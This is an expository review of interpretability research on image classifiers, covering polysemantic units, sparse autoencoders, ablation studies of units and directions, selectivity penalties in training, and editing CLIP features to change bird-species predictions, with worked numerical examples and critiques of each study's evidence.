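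Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, not on InceptionV1. In ResNet-50, one unit responds to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines. Another responds to pairs of dogs and to birds' wings, and a third to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Sorting the photographs by their contributions separated these meanings well. By the researchers' measurements, a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units were clearly polysemantic.

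An older method sorts the photographs by the activations of the entire layer. Its groups were less consistent, because those activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, and under the older method two photographs with this feature could count as very different if one also contained an aeroplane and the other a boat. Such objects have little effect on the contributions to the unit.

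Dreyer and colleagues scored the groups by cropping each photograph to the area that affected the unit's response and measuring the similarity of the crops with CLIP, an image-and-text model. This score can be wrong when the network groups things by shape. For example, one unit responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which CLIP rates as very different. The researchers think the unit responds to triangles, so it may have only one meaning. It would also have looked polysemantic if an annotator had labelled the photographs "windmill" and "dog".

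PURE doesn't change the classifier, which still has one unit and one set of outgoing weights for both meanings. It also uses only the 100 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, so it can miss a meaning that produces moderate activations. Dreyer and colleagues also found units with three apparent meanings, which two groups could not separate properly.

### Splitting a layer into new directions

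Sparse autoencoders analyze a whole layer at once, so they can find a feature that is spread over many units. They are therefore better suited to the car signal in *Zoom In*, where no single unit represents the car. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied them to the first five layers of InceptionV1. One unit in layer 3b responds to boundaries, and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to split this unit into a feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries in the same orientation.

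Another unit in layer 3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a separate feature for each orientation, and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the mixed feature weakened and the two separate features strengthened. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features the autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

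Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, none of which is an animal part. Bozoukov later studied the layers with animal features and trained an autoencoder on layer 4e, but doesn't report what happened to unit 55, the best-known polysemantic unit. None of these published analyses has therefore separated that unit's response to cats from its response to cars.

Anyone repeating this work could run into a problem with a widely available copy of InceptionV1, in a software library called Lucent. Gorton found that this copy handled one normalisation step slightly differently from the original, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Bozoukov also used Lucent and doesn't mention the problem, so the two studies may not have examined exactly the same network.

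Sparse autoencoders can create mixed features of their own. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this happens when two things often occur together. A dog's snout and ears appear in the same photographs so often that an autoencoder might encode them more efficiently with one feature. Cars and dogs should be easier to separate because they rarely appear together. Dog breeds may also be difficult to separate. In a LessWrong post about an autoencoder trained on a CLIP vision transformer, hugofry reports that the photographs that most strongly activated its dog features showed many breeds, while its features for other classes mixed categories far less.

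Good test scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders had to keep their directions close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Mixed units without a shortage

The superposition hypothesis is that some units respond to unrelated features, such as dog heads and cars, because the network has more features to represent than it has units. Other causes could produce the same mixed responses.

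One possible explanation for a unit that responds to both dogs and cars is that the features are rotated relative to the units. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, dog and car. The first unit could store 0.7 × dog + 0.7 × car, and the second 0.7 × dog − 0.7 × car. Both units respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions, and a polysemantic unit alone is not evidence of it. This explanation fits units in InceptionV1 less well, because the ReLU would remove the second unit's negative values for cars.

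Mixed units can also arise by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, shows with theory and experiments that they can form even when a network has plenty of units for all its features. Training starts from random weights, so two features may happen to have their strongest connection to the same unit. Training can then strengthen both connections instead of moving the features to separate units, partly because of regularisation (a penalty on large values) and noise.

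Such accidents need not be rare. If 100 features each start at a unit chosen at random from 1,000, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. About five pairs will therefore share one, even though about 900 units are free. Sharing should last longest between features that seldom appear together, such as those of dogs and cars, because it does little harm there.

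Lecomte and colleagues present this as an addition to the usual explanation, though it weakens the argument from the car unit in layer 4c. The separate car unit shows that InceptionV1 didn't mix cars with dogs through a failure to tell them apart. But random starting weights between layers 4c and 4d could have connected the car unit to dog units, and training might never have put strong pressure on the network to remove the connection. The resulting weights would be the same as if the network had mixed the two features to save space.

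One comparison in *PURE* fits poorly with a simple shortage of units. ResNet-34 has 512 units in its second-to-last layer, a quarter as many as ResNet-101, so a shortage should be more severe there, but its units seemed less mixed by the paper's measure. This is weak evidence, because the larger network may also learn more features and the score depends on how CLIP measures similarity. A better experiment would train InceptionV1 several times, with wider and narrower versions of layer 4d, and count how many dog units also respond to cars.

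Finally, some units may look mixed only because people group things differently from the network, as with the windmills and dogs' ears. Similarly, a unit in a language model that responds to both a river bank and a financial bank may be detecting the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which covers only language models, finds that shared words account for all but a small part of the overlap that standard measures attribute to superposition. A shared shape seems less likely to explain unit 55, because it would have to fit a cat's face, a furry leg and the front of a car.

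## Which classes a network loses when one unit is removed

A unit that responds to both cats and cars may be important for recognising cats, cars, both or neither. Removing the unit, known as ablation, can show which is true if the researcher records the effect on each class separately. In AlexNet, removing about nine units caused most of the drop in a class's score, but that network classified only 20 kinds of object. In 2018, two groups tested classifiers with hundreds of classes and reached opposite conclusions about whether individual units are worth studying. Much of the disagreement came from how they measured the effect of removing units.

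### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied why some networks do well on new pictures while others only memorise their training set. They trained networks on data with some of the labels shuffled, which a network can learn only by memorising, and then ablated increasing numbers of units in random order. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Similarly, among 200 networks trained on correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

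If good networks depend less on any single unit, units that respond much more to one class than to the others might not be very important. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks: a small non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes, six of them animals), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity, ablated the units one at a time, and measured how much the test loss rose.

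A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage its removal did. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure that also counts the small amounts of information a unit carries about many classes.

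Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods such as feature visualisation might mislead researchers by drawing attention to these units. They also noted that they had measured preferences for classes, not features. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about a unit that responds to drooping ears, which many breeds share.

### What the selectivity index measures

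To calculate the index, the researchers average a unit's activation over its map and then over all the pictures of each class. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean for all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 1 if a unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Values in between can be misleading. Suppose a unit in an ImageNet classifier has an average activation of 1 for 40 of the 1,000 classes and 0 for the rest. Then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 39/999, or 0.039, so the index is 0.961/1.039, or about 0.92. This suggests a highly selective unit, although the unit can't distinguish between any of its 40 classes. The table gives the index for other invented units.

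| Average activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| 1 for one cat class and one car class, 0 for the rest | 0.998 |
| 1 for 27 breeds of hound, pointer, spaniel and setter, 0 for the rest | 0.95 |
| 1 for all 118 dog breeds, 0 for the rest | 0.79 |
| 2 for beagles, 1 for everything else | 0.33 |

A polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars gets a nearly perfect score on the index. The general dog unit scores 0.79 but is useless for telling breeds apart, while the last unit scores only 0.33 but would help separate beagles from every other breed. A unit with a high score can therefore serve more than one class, and one with a low score may still be useful for fine-grained classification.

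### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can also hide a serious loss. If removing a unit costs five dog breeds 20 percentage points each and affects nothing else, accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes falls by

(5 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.1 points

The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the network now gets ten more photographs wrong in each of the five breeds, or 50 more out of 50,000. If it also got one more photograph right in each of 50 other classes, overall accuracy would not change.

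Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on photographs not used in training. For each unit, they recorded the fall in overall accuracy and the largest fall for any single class.

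One unit in layer 5 of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the total loss. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, the largest drop for any unit in the layer. For more than half of the layer's units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

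Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less than others for overall accuracy. But they also found that removing a more selective unit did more damage to the class that was worst affected. The two papers are therefore compatible. Removing a bed unit makes a network much worse at recognising bedrooms but has little effect on its overall accuracy across 365 scenes.

A unit's selectivity is only a rough guide to which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets, then used it to predict that class for each layer 5 unit in two others. It was right for 38% of the units when it used their selectivity for every class, and for 39% when it used their overlap with labelled concepts, a difference of three units out of 512. Both figures are far better than guessing among 365 classes.

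The paper's striking examples are all scenes. The ImageNet units it describes respond to wheels and to trade signs on a white background, and it names ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles as the classes damaged by removing the sign unit. The text names no animal class. The same pattern may well hold for dog breeds, since a beagle unit could matter to beagles as a bed unit matters to bedrooms, but these experiments don't establish it.

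### Random directions and dropout

The largest drop for any class is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, because the worst of several hundred classes will show a loss even if the changes are random. Suppose removing a unit alters whether the network is right on a tenth of the photographs, with gains and losses equally likely. Places has 200 test photographs per class, so the worst of its 365 classes would typically lose about 7 percentage points by chance. ImageNet has only 50 per class, and the worst of its 1,000 classes would lose about 14. A 50-point drop is far larger than either figure, but a 10-point drop for a single breed could be due to chance.

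As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units. They randomly rotated a layer's activations, which turned its units into an equal number of random mixtures, then set one mixture to zero and rotated everything back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture did. The difference in overall accuracy was very small. The large losses on individual classes therefore come from what the units specialise in, rather than from the size of the change.

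How far units specialise depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout in layer 5, switching off a random half of its units at each training step. A network trained this way can't rely on a single bed unit to recognise bedrooms, because that unit is switched off half the time. The worst-class drops became much smaller for every unit in the layer, and fewer units matched a nameable concept. In layer 4, which had no dropout, the worst-class drops grew. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also reduced the class-specific damage. If a breed classifier had been trained in one of these ways, removing a single ear unit might do little harm even if the network relied heavily on ears.

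### Removing several units together

Removing a few well-chosen units lowers accuracy much more. For each scene class, Zhou and colleagues removed layer 5 units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal reduced accuracy most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of photographs for choosing the units, so part of the loss may come from choosing units that fit the particular test photographs.

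*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem. The study used a VGG-16 network that had also learned to classify the 365 scenes. It ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy for a class on the training photographs, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on accuracy for new photographs. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to photographs of the class and all other photographs, so guessing scores 50%.

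The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effects of removing different groups of units.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy, ski resorts | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

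Balanced accuracy understates the loss. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty. Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced average balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

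The units that best matched a nameable concept tended to be important for many classes, while units that were important for one class or none were harder to interpret. If animal classifiers work the same way, a unit that clearly responds to drooping ears should be important for many hound and spaniel breeds, and looking only at the breed most affected by its removal would understate its role.

### An alligator, a spider and a cat

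There is less direct evidence about animals. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet. They plotted the losses for five example classes, including class 50, which is the American alligator in the usual numbering. Removing 10% of a layer's filters reduced performance on this class much more than on the other four in two of the layers, and less in another. So a layer's importance varies from class to class. But each group contained many filters, so the test can't show which ones the network used for alligators, or whether they detected scales, water or something else.

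Two papers from 2026 chose their units more carefully. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They estimated how much each channel contributed to the network's top logit by adding up gradients along a path, much as conductance does. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions, whereas most researchers train one on activations. Each feature it learned represents a group of channels that tend to raise a logit together.

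For the spider class "black widow", they ablated the most heavily weighted channels in the two groups most closely correlated with the class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across ImageNet's classes, choosing channels by their contributions rather than their activations meant that fewer had to be removed before the network could no longer recognise a class. The method also worked on a vision transformer, but less well.

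This is good evidence that a small part of ResNet-50 is specific to black widows, with two reservations. Melander and colleagues found the groups using the validation photographs and drew their test photographs from the same set. They also compared each target class with a randomly chosen one, which for a spider will usually be an unrelated class such as a dog or a piece of furniture. ImageNet has several other spider classes, including the tarantula and the wolf spider, so the channels might detect spiders in general, and comparison with a random class would seldom reveal this.

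The other paper, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), is a preprint by one independent researcher. Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat and traced each late-layer channel's activations back to the pixels to make a picture. Shu scored each channel by the share of its picture's energy (the squared pixel values) that fell on the cat's tail, then removed channels in order of this score and tested the network on all the Birman photographs in the test set.

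With 70% of the channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail channels were removed first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if the tail channels were removed last. The channels that score highly for the tail in one photograph therefore matter more for Birmans in general, but it is less clear that they matter because of the tail. Shu gives no ranking based on another region, such as the paws or the background, so the score may simply pick out channels that respond strongly to cats. Shu also doesn't report results for other breeds. Siamese cats have dark tails too, so removing a real tail detector should also affect their classification.

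### What else changes when a unit is set to zero

Removing a unit can lower accuracy on a breed even if the unit doesn't distinguish that breed from similar ones. Suppose a drooping-ear unit has an activation of 3 for both beagles and English foxhounds, and adds 0.5 times its activation to the beagle logit and 0.3 times its activation to the foxhound logit. On every photograph of either breed, it raises the beagle logit by 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6 more than the foxhound logit, and the rest of the network has adjusted during training to compensate. Removing the unit shifts all those photographs towards foxhound, so the network misclassifies some beagles as foxhounds and its accuracy on beagles falls.

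Accuracy on foxhounds would rise in this example, so researchers should check look-alike classes for gains as well as losses. In a small digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues found a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. A stricter test for beagles and foxhounds would check whether the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit is still higher for beagle images than for foxhound images, regardless of the network's decision threshold between the two classes.

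Zeroing a unit can also produce unnatural combinations of activations, and using the unit's average activation instead does not solve the problem. When Morcos and colleagues tried this in a CIFAR-10 network, it did more damage than zeroing, probably because the average is itself an unusual value. If an ear unit outputs 4 on one photograph in 20 and zero on the others, its average is 0.2, and using that value adds a weak ear response to every photograph without ears. This is harmless for one unit, but the experiment removed many units together.

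An output of zero may also carry information. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines channels in ImageNet classifiers that become less active when a particular pattern appears. For each channel in the final layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a corner and measured how much the activation fell. Features of one class often suppressed channels that responded to features of a similar class. If beagle features excite a unit and foxhound features suppress it, an output of zero is partly evidence of a foxhound. Ablating that unit on a photograph of a beagle would then give the later layers false evidence of a foxhound as well as removing evidence of a beagle. The analysis of similar classes is qualitative, so it can't show how often this happens.

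### Units that can replace each other

Suppose two ear units each add 2 to the margin between the beagle score and the next-highest class score in a photo of a beagle, and without them the beagle score would be 1 below that other score. The margin is 3 with both units and 1 with either one, but with neither the network misclassifies the photo. Ablating the units one at a time does not reduce accuracy, so both look dispensable.

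Meyes and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their digit classifier, which had only 20 units in its first hidden layer. When they removed two particular units together, the network failed on more than half of the 6s it had still recognised after losing either unit alone. Large networks can contain far more such duplicates. Shu's network still gave Birmans a probability of 0.83 after losing a random 70% of the layer's channels.

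Retraining can recover much of the accuracy a network loses when filters are removed. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers in VGG-19, then retrained the later layers on ImageNet. After one pass through the training set, top-five accuracy was within 1 percentage point of its original level. Even with about 80% of the layer's filters removed, it recovered to within 4 points. The remaining filters could evidently supply most of what the later layers needed, but the later layers had to learn to use them. Recovery after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original network had duplicates of the removed filters. Testing what the original network relies on requires ablation without retraining.

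*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an exception. Its experiments removed neurons according to the size of their weights, then retrained the networks for 20 passes. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered on CIFAR-10 after most removals, but stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance, after losing the top 10% of neurons by weight. An untrained ResNet-18 learns CIFAR-10 far better than that in 20 passes, so the removal may have blocked the signal through the network altogether. If so, the result is weak evidence of what the missing neurons had detected.

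### Networks trained to be less selective

Even a perfect ablation shows only how a finished network depends on its units. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding the selectivity index to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (mean selectivity)

The mean covers all the convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

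In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6% with no penalty on selectivity. A moderate penalty reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. When selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy returned to its original level, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet could lose almost all its selectivity while losing about 2 points of accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that in a follow-up study, less selective networks also coped better with naturalistic corruptions of their input. The paper suggests that class selectivity in single units may distract anyone trying to understand a network.

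The penalty discourages part detectors as well as breed detectors. With 200 classes, a unit that responded equally to ten floppy-eared breeds and to nothing else would have a selectivity of 0.91. But the penalty applies to average selectivity, so a layer could reach 0.22 with a tenth of its units at 0.91 and the rest at about 0.14. Leavitt and Morcos did not look at what individual units detected, so the more accurate network may still have had some units that detected ears.

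Penalizing selectivity in single units might also have moved class information into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective directions. These directions became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into mixtures of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective directions changed little. Those layers feed the class scores almost directly, so they need to keep the classes apart in some form. In such a network, removing the right direction could still greatly reduce accuracy on a breed, even if removing one unit might not reduce it much for any breed.

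This is consistent with the 50-point loss for waterfalls. A network can learn to recognise waterfalls without a waterfall unit, but a network that has learned to use one depends on it.

When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded units in ResNet-18 for favouring one class, even the smallest reward they tried reduced accuracy significantly, and the largest brought it down to about 25%. Most units remained active for at least 80% of images even after accuracy had clearly fallen, so units that stayed silent for most images did not cause the drop. Accuracy may have fallen because a unit for a shared part, such as a drooping ear, helps identify many breeds, and the reward discourages this sharing. That would fit Bau and colleagues' finding that the units with the clearest meanings are important for many classes.

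## Features for plumage and other species traits in vision transformers

Ablation can show that a network relies on a unit, but a trait such as blue plumage may not have its own unit. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions in vision transformers that represent traits. Researchers have used SAE features to change a classifier's prediction from one bird species to another, locate body parts of fish, and write descriptions of insects. The evidence ranges from a few chosen photographs to measurements on thousands.

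### Why transformers call for directions

In InceptionV1, a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with individual units during training. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. No ReLU acts on the list itself. Rotating the list's 768 entries into new mixtures and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would barely change the network's outputs, so training puts little pressure on a feature such as blue feathers to occupy a single entry. Because of superposition, the list may also hold more than 768 features, in which case they could not each have their own entry.

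An SAE addresses both problems by learning directions that need not line up with the entries and can far outnumber them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns a token's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, and the decoder rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one SAE feature, so x̂ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b to minimise

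loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_k

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, so a feature has to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. The program also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise it could double a direction and halve the activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Here is an invented example with a list of only two numbers and three features. The direction for blue feathers is (1, 0), the one for a dark bill is (0, 1) and the one for a yellow chest is (−0.6, 0.8). A patch of a blue jay has the activations x = (4, 1), and λ is 1. Suppose the encoder multiplies x by each direction and subtracts 0.5:

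blue feathers = ReLU(4 − 0.5) = 3.5

dark bill = ReLU(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

yellow chest = ReLU(−2.4 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0

The reconstruction is (3.5, 0.5), which misses x by 0.5 in each number. The squared error is 0.5 and the penalty is 4, for a loss of 4.5. A perfect reconstruction with activations of 4 and 1 would have a loss of 5, so minimizing the loss trades a small error for lower activations. The same trade-off removes weak features. If the dark bill had a strength of 0.4, the best activation for it would be zero.

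The penalty also makes strong activations too small, as with the 3.5 for blue feathers. A variant called a top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

### Turning an encoder into a bird classifier

CLIP and DINOv3 are encoders that output tokens, not class scores, so both need an extra step to classify a bird. CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions, while Meta's DINOv3 learned from photographs alone.

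One way to identify species with a vision transformer is to train a linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on labelled photographs and trains one weighted sum per species on the summary token. CLIP can also identify species zero-shot, meaning without labelled photographs. The researcher encodes a caption for each species, such as "a photo of a blue jay", and picks the caption whose encoding is most similar to the photograph's.

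The usual test is CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 that reached 79.9% accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 55.1% with the same encoder for zero-shot classification, which matches images to captions. CLIP's summary token therefore contains much information about species that caption matching does not use.

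### Taking the blue out of a blue jay

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. They chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the resulting features, so their judgement of what looks meaningful influenced the result.

To find a plumage feature, a user marks patches on the wing of a blue jay in a CUB photograph. The program sums each feature's activations over those patches, selects the features with the highest totals, and shows ImageNet photographs that activate them strongly. The photographs for one feature showed similar blue feathers, so the researchers took it to be a feature for blue plumage.

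They then reduced that feature and ran the rest of the network. Before changing anything, the program records the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and it adds this error back afterwards. An unedited photograph therefore produces exactly the original activations. If the program lowers feature k to zero, the whole procedure amounts to one subtraction:

x′ = x − f_k d_k

where d_k is the feature's direction. In the invented example, removing blue feathers changes (4, 1) to (0.5, 1). Suppose that a classifier used these two numbers directly, with weights of (1, 0.5) for the blue jay and (0.2, 1.2) for Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey relative.

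| | Blue jay logit | Clark's nutcracker logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations (4, 1) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Without blue feathers (0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The classifier's answer changes to Clark's nutcracker, although that bird's logit also falls. Some blue remains because the SAE had assigned 0.5 of it to the error. Suppressing a feature can therefore underestimate how much the classifier relies on a trait.

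In the real network, the prediction also changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. The effect is less direct than in the example, because the SAE describes patches at layer 11 and the linear probe uses the summary token after layer 12. Changes to the patches reach the probe through the attention in the last layer. Stevens and colleagues give three more examples with birds.

| Original answer | Suppressed feature | New answer |
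|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars and no red |

### Four photographs are not a success rate

In all four cases, the new species resembles the old one except for the missing trait. The researchers selected these examples, so they are weaker evidence than a random sample would be. Four such results in a random sample would be unlikely if the network's predictions had merely become unreliable. CUB's 5,794 test photographs and the 24,576 features make about 142 million pairs to choose from, although most features are inactive in any one photograph.

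A plausible new answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier's second choice for a blue jay will often be a related bird, whatever lowered the first choice's score. Suppressing an unrelated feature, or adding a random change of the same size, might also produce Clark's nutcracker. The Canada warbler example is somewhat better evidence because the trait is so specific, but it needs the same control.

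The paper calls the control over features reliable but reports no success rate. Measuring one would be fairly easy, since CUB has about 29 test photographs per species. A researcher could suppress the blue feature in every test photograph of a blue jay, count how often the prediction changes and to which species, and repeat the test with other active features. Suppressing the blue feature in photographs of cardinals and sparrows would show whether it also changes predictions for birds without blue feathers.

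Stevens and colleagues checked for side effects in another task, in which DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, labels every patch of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature in all patches changed the labels for sand to "earth" and "water" and left the other labels largely unchanged. The researchers again chose which examples to show, and they acknowledge that finding features suitable for such edits still takes manual exploration.

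### A feature that gulls share

A blue jay's colour distinguishes it from most birds. Gulls are harder to tell apart by colour because many species are grey above and white below. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on CLIP's summary token, using CUB's training photographs without their labels, and counted how often feature 511 was active for each species.

| Species | Photographs with feature 511 active |
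|---|---|
| Western gull | 29 of 30 |
| Glaucous-winged gull | 28 of 29 |
| Heermann's gull | 28 of 30 |
| California gull | 27 of 30 |
| Herring gull | 25 of 30 |
| Ivory gull | 23 of 30 |
| Mallard | 23 of 30 |
| Least tern | 23 of 30 |
| Red-legged kittiwake | 17 of 23 |
| Ring-billed gull | 21 of 30 |

The feature was almost never active for warblers, buntings or hummingbirds. It therefore separates gulls from songbirds very well but is nearly useless for telling gull species apart. If a photograph is equally likely to show a Western gull or a California gull, knowing that the feature is active changes the odds to only about 52 to 48. The strength of the activation might carry more information, but the table records only whether the feature was active.

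Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the feature as a grey upper side and a white underside, which fits its strongest photographs but not all the species in the table. Ivory gulls are white all over, adult Heermann's gulls have grey undersides, and mallards are ducks. The feature was also active for 53% of horned puffins and 40% of white pelicans. All these birds live near water, so water in the background could explain part of the response. The summary token has no activation map that could show whether it does, but photographs of gulls away from water, such as in car parks, would help test this.

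They contrast it with feature 3067, which they interpret as a white throat with a dark eye, shared by unrelated birds. But four of the five species for which feature 3067 is most often active are kingfishers, led by the ringed kingfisher at 60%, so it may be a weak kingfisher feature instead. Neither example is specific to a single gull species, and the paper reports no feature that is.

### What amplifying features does to accuracy

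Chatzoudis and colleagues did not amplify the gull feature alone. They amplified all the features that were active in a photograph, whatever they were, and measured zero-shot accuracy. If γ is the factor by which they multiply the activations and s is the size of the step, the new summary token is

x′ = x + s(γ − 1)(x̂ − b)

scaled back to its original length. Here b is the SAE's constant, which starts out as the average of all the training photographs' tokens. With an accurate reconstruction, x̂ is close to x, so amplifying every active feature simply moves the photograph away from the average one.

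This has a consequence for look-alike species. Write α for s(γ − 1) and t_c for the caption of species c. Ignoring a normalisation step, the ranking of the species then depends on

t_c · x − (α / (1 + α)) · t_c · b

The second term is the same for every photograph, so the method lowers the scores of captions that match the average bird photograph well. Suppose a photograph of a Western gull scores 0.31 for its own caption and 0.32 for "herring gull", and the average bird scores 0.26 and 0.30 for the same two captions. With α at 1, the program subtracts half of the average bird's score from each. The "Western gull" caption ends at 0.18 and "herring gull" at 0.17, so the answer is now correct without a feature for the gull's legs or bill.

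The table shows accuracy on CUB for two versions of CLIP. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches than ViT-B/16.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 51.8% | 55.1% |
| SAE reconstruction in place of the token | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| All active features amplified | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Features that differ between neighbours, CLIP's labels | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| Features that differ between neighbours, true labels | 58.8% | 61.9% |

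With everything amplified, ViT-B/32 classified 54 more of the 5,794 photographs correctly. The gain is small, but a larger version of CLIP also improved, from 62.5% to 64.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has more varied classes, the two smaller versions gained 3.5 and 4.1 points. The paper gives no separate scores for gulls.

These gains are weak evidence of what the features mean. On CIFAR-100, 13 SAEs of different sizes produced accuracies between 64.1% and 64.6%, even though they sometimes moved the photographs in very different directions (with a similarity of only 0.14, where 1 means identical). The paper's baselines don't include moving each photograph away from the average without an SAE, which would be a useful comparison.

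The SAE also has to suit the photographs it is used on. With a single SAE trained on a mixture of three datasets, in which birds were a small minority, amplification lowered accuracy on CUB by 3.0 and 5.8 points. This SAE's squared error on CUB was 1.93 times that of always predicting the average. Skipping amplification for photographs with a large error restored the original accuracy, but only because nearly every bird photograph was skipped.

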